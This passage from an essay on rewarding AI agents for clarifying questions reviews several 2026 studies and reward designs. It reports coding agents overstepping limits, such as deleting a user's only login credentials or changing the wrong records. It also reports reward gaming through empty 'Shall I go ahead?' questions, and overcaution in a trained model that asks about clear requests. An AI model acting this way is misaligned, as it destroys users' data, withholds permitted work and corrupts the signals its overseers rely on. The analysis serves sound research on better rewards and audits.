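Penalties can also cut useful questions, as they did in Sun and colleagues' experiment, and an agent that doesn't ask often guesses. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five combinations of agent software and model on 69 software maintenance tasks, such as deleting stale branches of code, with nobody approving the agents' actions. Each task's instruction had 32 versions, which differed in how clearly they stated the action, how exactly they identified the target and how far a mistake would spread.

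When the agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or did more than they should have in 55.8–67.8% of cases, depending on the combination. The main cause was a vague target. The share of actions that hit a wrong object rose from 9.6% with an exact target to 75.1% with the vaguest descriptions. Agents acted almost as often when a mistake would spread to shared or production systems (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%).

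The combination that used DeepSeek-V4 asked a question in only 1.7% of runs. It completed the most tasks safely (36.8%), but also hit the wrong target most often (31.8%). A reward that counted only successes would favour it over agents that asked more often. The comparison disadvantages those agents because a question ended the run before they could use the answer.

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem with harmless requests. In one task, the user wanted to tidy a folder that held rubbish, project files and the only copy of some login credentials. Three of the four coding agents deleted the credentials. Across 500 tasks, the three products that act freely overstepped in 5.4–27.7% of runs, depending on the product and model. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, overstepped in 0.2–4.5%. The products differ in other ways, so asking may not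 explain the whole gap. *SNARE* (2026), a later benchmark of four agents and five models, found overstepping in 19.51% of harmless tasks.

Qu and colleagues also removed the part of the request that stated what the agent was allowed to do, and Claude Code's rate of overstepping on matched tasks rose from 0% to 17.1%. The answer to a good clarification question could supply the same information, although in this experiment it came from the original request.

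Ji and colleagues argue that rewards for completion encourage agents to act when they should hesitate. They recommend rewarding an agent for asking when the target or scope is unclear and for acting when both are clear, with more caution before irreversible steps. They did not train an agent this way. Their proposal would at least vary with the stakes, whereas a fixed penalty for each question is the same whether the question saves a minute of work or prevents the loss of a database.

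An agent could also avoid a per-question penalty by combining several questions into one. If the developer responded by penalising questions by length, the agent would have a reason to shorten "Do you mean inactive accounts or duplicates?" to "OK to proceed?"

### Checking questions against a list of missing details

A developer can instead penalize only the questions that miss the point. Zhao and colleagues, who built the AskBench benchmark by removing details from exam questions, used those details to train a model. A judge model holds the list of what is missing and scores each message before the final turn:

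- −2.0 if the model gives its final answer too early
- −0.8 if it asks a question that targets nothing on the list
- 0.8 if its question targets some of the missing details
- 1.0 if its question targets all of them

On the final turn, a correct answer earns 1.0, a wrong answer −1.0 and yet another question −2.0.

In the customer records task, the only entry on the list is the meaning of "old". The neutral question earns 1.0 and the empty question earns −0.8. The leading question, "You mean the inactive accounts, right?", would probably also earn 1.0 because it asks about the same detail. Only the score for the final result can distinguish the leading question from the neutral one, and only if some simulated users say yes when they mean no.

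When an agent can't think of a useful question, the reward also favours asking a pointless one over answering at once, because the penalty is 0.8 for a pointless question and 2.0 for an immediate answer. The larger penalty makes sense for training requests that always have something missing, but many real requests are complete.

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and its accuracy on requests with missing details rose from 33.2% to 61.5%. The share of answers it gave after obtaining every missing detail rose from 21.4% to 67.9%. It asked a redundant question in 3.0% of cases, up from 0.3%. A second version, trained to correct users' false claims, asked redundant questions in 46.3% of cases when tested on such claims.

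The trained model also became less likely to answer clear requests directly. On IN3, a separate set of tasks, it asked questions on 94.1% of the vague ones, up from 64.7% for the original model. But it answered only 62.5% of the clear ones directly, down from 100%. The reported shares for clear tasks are all multiples of one eighth, so there may have been very few of them. Zhao and colleagues describe the change as a conservative bias that developers can adjust.

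A model could exploit the formula in two ways. A question that covers every missing detail gets the top score even if it also covers twenty others, so a long checklist would do as well as a precise question. The formula also rewards the model for asking about a detail it has already asked about. If the rewards for successive turns add up, asking about "old" twice earns more than asking once.

### Asking for what users can tell

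A question can target something important that the user has no way of knowing. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model called Clariti to write questions about incomplete bug reports. A simulated user answered them from the complete report, and a separate coding agent then tried to fix the bug. Clariti's reward was the average of four scores:

- Non-redundancy is the share of questions that the incomplete report doesn't already answer.
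- Diversity is the share of questions that don't resemble each other or questions about other reports.
- Answerability is the share of questions that the complete report answers.
- Relevance is the average importance of the kinds of information requested.

A set of questions that fails one of these checks gets no reward and doesn't reach the next. The order matters because a redundant question is easy to answer. For example, if a report states that a build failed with exit code 1, the user can answer "What exit code does the build return?", but the agent learns nothing.

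To set the importance weights, the researchers hid different kinds of information from bug reports and measured how well each kind predicted the agent's success. Information about the error received the highest weight (0.340) and references to outside material the lowest (0.065). The researchers treat this ranking as tentative because the estimates were uncertain.

The coding agent fixed 36.8% of 250 bugs with Clariti's questions, compared with 22.4% without any questions and 41.6% with the complete reports. It fixed 35.6% with GPT-5's questions, only three fewer bugs than with Clariti's. But GPT-5 asked an average of 5.1 questions per report, while Clariti asked 3.0.

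Results from Vijayvargiya and colleagues suggest that rewarding answerability alone would favour easy questions, although they didn't train a model that way. Without the relevance score, answerability rose from 37.3% to 39.0%, while the share of bugs fixed fell to 32.0%. A version trained only to imitate example questions also had higher answerability, at 38.2%, but its questions led to fixes for just 24.2% of bugs, partly because it asked only 1.5 questions per report.

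Answerability is still necessary. Removing it from the reward lowered success to 24.4%, almost as low as with no questions at all. The researchers think questions users couldn't answer filled the agent's context with useless material.

"Shall I go ahead?" would score poorly on the first two measures, because the request to clean up the records already answers it and the same wording would fit any task. "You mean the inactive accounts, right?" would not, because it is as specific and answerable as the neutral question. All four scores measure the information requested, not how the wording affects the answer.

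Because the scores are averages, a model can keep its score high by asking fewer questions. One safe question can score as well as five good ones, even if it leaves four important gaps. Clariti sensibly asked nothing about one report where GPT-5 asked only unanswerable questions, but the reward is the same whether a model has nothing useful to ask or has missed something. The weights could also lead a model to request error messages by default, since they reflect what usually matters rather than what a particular report lacks.

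### Rewarding what the answer adds

Another approach rewards the effect of the user's reply, regardless of how the question is worded. *CIGAsk*, the training method from *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, uses the information-gain score described earlier. A fixed model, separate from the agent in training, computes the score from the reply using natural logarithms. The method limits the score to between −0.5 and 2.0 and multiplies it by 0.3.

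Suppose the fixed model starts with the same probabilities as the agent, 0.6 for archiving and 0.4 for deleting duplicates. The reward for each question alone, before any score for the finished task, then compares as follows with a fixed charge and with Zhao and colleagues' list:

| | Fixed charge | List of missing details | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | −1 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
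| Leading question | −1 | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| Empty question | −1 | −0.8 | 0 |
| No question | 0 | −2.0 | 0 |

Only information gain scores all three questions differently. It gives the leading question a lower reward because a mistaken yes makes the correct result less probable. If the simulated user always tells the truth, the leading question also earns 0.20. The experiments used GPT-4o as a cooperative simulated user. According to the paper, the method still needs tests with noisier replies and real people.

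The predictor is fixed so that training can't change how questions are scored. If the agent scored its own questions, it could earn more reward by getting worse at guessing without the reply, which would make every reply look more helpful. When a comparison run replaced the fixed model with the agent's current version, the overlap between the agent's answers and the correct ones fell from 0.795 to 0.607 on a scale from 0 to 1. On answers that followed a question, it fell from 0.768 to 0.359. The agent also asked about only 23.3% of ambiguous queries, compared with 87.3% with the fixed model. These results support fixing the predictor, though each version had only one training run.

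Information gain can reward a question only if the agent asks one, so *CIGAsk* also adds 0.3 when the agent asks about an ambiguous query and subtracts 0.3 when it fails to ask about one or asks about a clear query. These adjustments don't depend on what the agent asks. If a correct clean-up scores 1 and a wrong one 0, an agent that asks "Shall I go ahead?" and then guesses earns 0.9 on average before the method rescales the rewards, while one that guesses without asking earns 0.3. Asking the neutral question earns the most, 1.5, but an agent that never discovers it has a strong incentive to ask the empty one.

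The experiments didn't show that happening. Removing the bonus roughly doubled the share of failed questions, in which the model mostly answered its own question or merely restated the query. But the full method asked unnecessary questions on 26.0% of clear queries, compared with 3.6% for a version without the bonus. The method also requires someone to label each training query as ambiguous or clear, and the information-gain score requires a known correct answer.

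*InfoPO*, the method of Kong and colleagues, doesn't need either. It compares the probability of the agent's next action after the real reply with the probability of the same action after the message "No information found." The reward is the average difference in log-probability across the tokens of that action. The model being trained does the scoring, so the scoring changes as the model learns.

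*InfoPO* has a larger problem with approval-seeking questions because it rewards any change in the next action, whether or not the change is an improvement. If a user answers "yes" to "Shall I go ahead?", the agent becomes more likely to start archiving than it would be after "No information found." The question could therefore earn a reward even though the answer doesn't reveal which records are old. This is an inference from the formula. An answer-swap test that compares only yes with no has a similar weakness.

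Kong and colleagues checked whether the reward could be gamed by asking vague, open questions to draw out long replies. Among the 10% of turns with the highest information reward, 58.8% were targeted questions and 12.4% were generic open ones. Reply length correlated only weakly with the reward (0.157). These results are reassuring about questions like "Can you tell me more?", but they may not apply to confirmation questions that invite a one-word yes.

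As a safeguard, the method gives the information reward the most weight when all attempts at a task get the same task score, and less as the scores diverge. Without this adjustment, the model asked generic questions much more often and conversations became longer. But early in training, all attempts got the same score in 38.4% of groups on one benchmark and 76.3% on another. In those groups, the information reward alone determines which questions the model learns to ask.

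The task score remains essential. When Kong and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on the information reward alone, it averaged 0.312 across their benchmarks, compared with 0.455 for the full method. The model learned to collect replies without making good use of them.

### Judging a question by what follows

The methods so far score a question through a formula. Approval could do the same job if people gave it later. Zhang and colleagues designed a labelling procedure that continues the conversation past the first reply. Each annotator answers the clarifying question according to what they meant, reads the model's final answer and judges whether it is the one they wanted. The procedure then ranks each possible first message by the share of annotators it satisfied:

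score = (number of annotators who got the answer they expected) ÷ (number of annotators)

When a question and a direct answer score the same, preferring the direct answer discourages empty questions. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators want the inactive accounts archived and 40 want the duplicates deleted. Archiving at once satisfies 60. Asking "Shall I go ahead?" and then archiving whatever they reply also satisfies 60, so the agent does better to archive without asking. The leading question satisfies about 75, and the neutral question satisfies all 100.

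If the annotators are people, the procedure also shows them the harm a leading question can do. An annotator who carelessly says yes sees the wrong records deleted and gives the question a lower rating.

Zhang and colleagues used simulated users for both training and testing. In the tests, the simulated user declined to answer questions that didn't address the ambiguity, and the researchers discarded any reply that gave away the final answer, so the model got no credit for merely prompting the simulated user to reveal it. The trained models were also about 3% more accurate at judging when to ask than models trained with existing methods. The tests used short factual questions with known answers, so they are indirect evidence about agents that change files or databases.

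For work with no known answer, a developer could ask users to rate the agent's question after they have seen the result. A user who has just found the wrong accounts archived is unlikely to give "Shall I go ahead?" a high rating. But these ratings only reflect mistakes the user has noticed. If nobody needs the archived accounts until the end of the year, a user who rates the question in March may still rate it highly. An agent trained on such ratings could therefore learn to ask questions that please the user, rather than good ones, whenever mistakes are slow to show up.

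Luck also affects the rating. In the example, the agent guesses right 60% of the time, so most people who answer the empty question will be satisfied with the result. The developer has to compare average ratings across many tasks, including ones where the agent did not ask a question, to see that the empty question did not help.

### Checking what happened after a yes

Developers who train agents on users' clicks can't always wait for a considered rating, but they can stop rewarding a yes. Under the click reward calculated earlier, the empty question earned 0.72 on average, the leading question 0.58 and the neutral question 0. If a yes earned nothing, the agent would have no incentive to seek one.

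If training keeps the reward for a yes, the penalty for a bad result found in an audit has to be large. The agent gets a wrong result after a yes in 38.8% of tasks where it asks the empty question, and in 24% of tasks where it asks the leading one. If auditors examine every task, a penalty of about 1.9 per mistake cancels the advantage of the empty question, and about 2.4 cancels that of the leading question. If they examine one task in twenty, the penalties have to be about 37 and 48. Penalties this rare and heavy make training erratic, because most bad questions go unpunished and a few are penalised severely. Rewarding only audited results, and not the yes itself, avoids this problem.

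The benchmark built by Ji and colleagues shows what an audit could examine. For each task, they list the objects the agent should change and everything it must leave alone. A program compares the state of the system before and after the run with both lists. This comparison shows whether the agent did the intended work, changed the wrong object or changed more than it should have, and it doesn't require asking anyone whether they are satisfied. For the customer records, an auditor would need to ask the user which records they meant, then check that the agent changed all of those and no others.

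Writing such lists takes effort, so a company could write them for only a sample of tasks. The sample should include tasks in which the agent asked nothing. Otherwise, the agent could avoid scrutiny by guessing without asking, much as Cursor's coding agent avoided penalties by asking questions instead of editing.

The developer also has to decide how to score a question that leads to a refusal. If the audit confirms that a refused deletion would have been wrong, the agent should get credit for asking. But an agent that gets credit for every refusal could propose absurd actions just to have them refused, so the credit should depend on whether the agent had good reason to consider the action.

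### Writing down when to ask

Developers also give models written instructions about when to ask. OpenAI's Model Spec rightly ties questions to uncertainty about the user's intent, but it leaves the model to decide when it is uncertain enough to ask.

An instruction to ask first is a poor substitute for judging when a question is needed. Two of the training papers tested a prompt called First Ask Then Answer, with different results. On AskBench, where every request lacked something, it raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 33.2% to 49.1%. In the main *CIGAsk* test, where only 16% of the queries were ambiguous, the same prompt made the model ask about every query, and its score fell from 0.312 to 0.177. A prompt that let the model choose whether to ask did better overall, but the model asked about 41.0% of clear queries and only 32.9% of ambiguous ones.

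The software around a model affects whether it asks questions. In Ji and colleagues' tests, the model Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 31.8% of runs with OpenAI's own Codex software, but in 10.5% with another program, OpenCode. With OpenCode, it more often stopped after describing a plan. The researchers suspect that Codex makes asking easier by giving the model a dedicated tool for it, though they didn't test this separately.

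A rule can also encourage the approval-seeking it is meant to prevent. If it only requires the agent to get the user's agreement before a deletion, the agent can comply by asking "Shall I go ahead?" Ji and colleagues recommend that the software require a structured confirmation before irreversible or broad actions. This confirmation could require the agent to state exactly which records it will delete, how many there are, whether it can restore them and which other reading of the request it considered. Unlike "Shall I go ahead?", the question "This will permanently delete 4,000 accounts; continue?" already includes some of this information.

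Users may skim a long form as readily as they approve permission prompts, so the form works best if it appears only when the stakes justify it. The agent could still fill in the last field with an implausible alternative to make its own guess look obvious. A judge model could detect this by comparing the field with what the agent found in the database. If the agent had found thousands of duplicates, for example, the comparison would show that it had left out the interpretation that mattered.
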